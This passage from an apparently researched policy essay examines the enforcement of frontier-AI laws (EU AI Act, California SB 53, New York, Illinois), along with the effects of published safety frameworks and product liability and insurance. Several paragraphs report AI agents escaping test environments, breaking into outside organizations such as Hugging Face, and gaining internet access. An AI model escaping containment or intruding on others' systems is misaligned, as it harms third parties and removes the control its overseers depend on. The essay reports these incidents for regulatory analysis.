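If delay costs the developer $200 million a month, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about 3.6 hours of delay. Ten violations in California would bring at most $10 million in fines. New York originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment brought them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original fines would not have deterred this developer either.

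The maximum European fine would deter the developer, but only if it expected to be fined close to that amount. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google about $1 billion under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. That was roughly 0.25% of its parent company's 2025 revenue, while the law allowed up to 10%. As the last row shows, a fine equally far below the AI Act's maximum would cost the developer in the example only $30 million.

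The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Google fine, The Next Web reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

Nobody knows how likely regulators are to detect a violation. The European Commission said that 40 of the 140 people in its AI Office, which enforces the Act for these models, worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A panel of 60 outside experts can alert the office to dangers, and it held a special meeting in October 2026 about models escaping control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). But much of what regulators learn comes from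 the companies. A company may disclose less if it expects a large fine for disclosing an incident and a small chance of being caught hiding one.

Employees can also expose violations. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations, but this protection mainly covers those whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois also has confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

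Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can order changes to a model or restrict its sale, which could cost the developer much more than $30 million. A public finding that a company lied about its safety work could also cause staff and investors to leave. The American fines probably matter mostly because they establish publicly that a developer broke its promise.

### Enforcement to date

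The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked some developers of advanced models how they protect their models from theft. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company must answer a formal request. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company that refuses, misleads it or blocks a model evaluation, even if the company has committed no other violation.

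Before the Commission had the power to demand information, officials depended more on companies' goodwill. They sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The new power may therefore improve safety somewhat even if the Commission never imposes the maximum fine.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organizations during tests. It had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office wanted to know, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

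The Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

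Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first test of the rules' limits, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had affected customers in the EU.

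Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording and is strongest for a model its developer never released. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that a company selling such models in Europe must also manage the risks of building them. Similarly, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

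If the exemption covers escapes, the EU's large fines won't apply to one of the protections outsiders most need from developers. California's much smaller fines would still apply to a large developer that ignored its own rules for internal use, because SB 53 expressly covers the development and internal use of frontier models.

There is less public information about enforcement in the states. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and California keeps incident reports confidential. California's emergency office must publish anonymized summaries each year, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how often developers have reported incidents.

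American authorities and private groups are also using older laws. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands in October for documents about safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny lists both actions. A general law against hacking could apply to a test that a specialized AI law exempts.

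### Whether published frameworks changed

There is little evidence so far that the laws made developers' published safety frameworks stricter. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, although it found some of their reporting inconsistent and insufficient. If SB 53's minimum requirements are close to what these companies were already doing, the law will probably improve the weakest frameworks and leave the others much the same.

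The best-known changes to company safety policies in 2026 went in opposite directions. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, soon after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI tightened its rules on testing and release in the autumn, after one of its models gained internet access. That incident explains OpenAI's change better than the law does, and there is no public evidence that the law caused Anthropic's.

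SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework. The company must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but the state doesn't have to approve the justification. The developer in the fine example could therefore replace "we will test every model for a month" with "we will test every model for as long as we consider appropriate", and then release the model early without breaking its promise.

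Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making them. A company that expected no penalty could promise a strict test and quietly skip it when rushed, but its lawyers may now recommend vaguer wording. The vaguer framework would be more honest but would give the public less to hold the company to. Comparing how many specific, checkable commitments each framework contained before and after the laws took effect could show which effect is larger, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

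### Smaller firms and minimum compliance

Technology companies have repeatedly objected that the AI Act slows innovation by making them hire lawyers instead of engineers, Euronews reports. Compliance costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A compliance team that costs $6 million a year would take up 1% of revenue at a developer that earns $600 million, but 0.015% at one that earns $40 billion.

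The state laws answer most of this objection by leaving small companies out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A clinic that uses another company's model for its chatbot therefore has no duties under the RAISE Act. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but California and New York can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

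Objectors have a somewhat stronger case against the EU's law, because its documentation and copyright rules cover general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk. But those rules are much lighter than the duties for the most advanced models. They also save work for small companies that build on a model, since the provider must give them information they would otherwise have to find themselves.

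An attacker could turn to a small, exempt developer with weak safeguards. A developer could also fall outside the state laws by training a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and it told a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Another objection is that a legal minimum leads companies to do only what the law requires. If a court or customer treats compliance as proof of safety, a developer gains little by going further. In one of the models discussed earlier, a minimum slightly below current practice can even reduce safety.

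This danger is limited where the law sets no common level, as in California, which doesn't require a particular amount of testing. A developer can weaken its own promises, but competitors, researchers and journalists can see the change and its stated justification. Publication works less well when the framework is vague or the developer has redacted important details, which the state laws allow to protect trade secrets or security.

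Regulators can also raise the minimum standard over time. The European code calls for evaluations to keep up with the state of the art, so a test that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. New York's office can require more reporting without a new law. Both approaches depend on officials who know good practice, and the AI Office has been working out who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

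### Product liability and insurance

Developers may also spend more on safety if they have to compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software and AI. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

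This would help a patient injured by a faulty medical chatbot. The company that supplied the underlying model could also be liable if a defect in the model caused the injury. A business could not claim for servers damaged by an AI agent, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property they use solely for work. Victims of a weapons attack would have a harder case, because they would need to show that weak safeguards made the model defective and that its help contributed to the attack.

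A developer can buy insurance against some AI losses. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But some general insurers have been moving away from covering AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

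An insurer that excludes AI harm has no reason to ask developers for tests or to charge careless developers more. The developer then bears the loss itself, which also gives it a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets.
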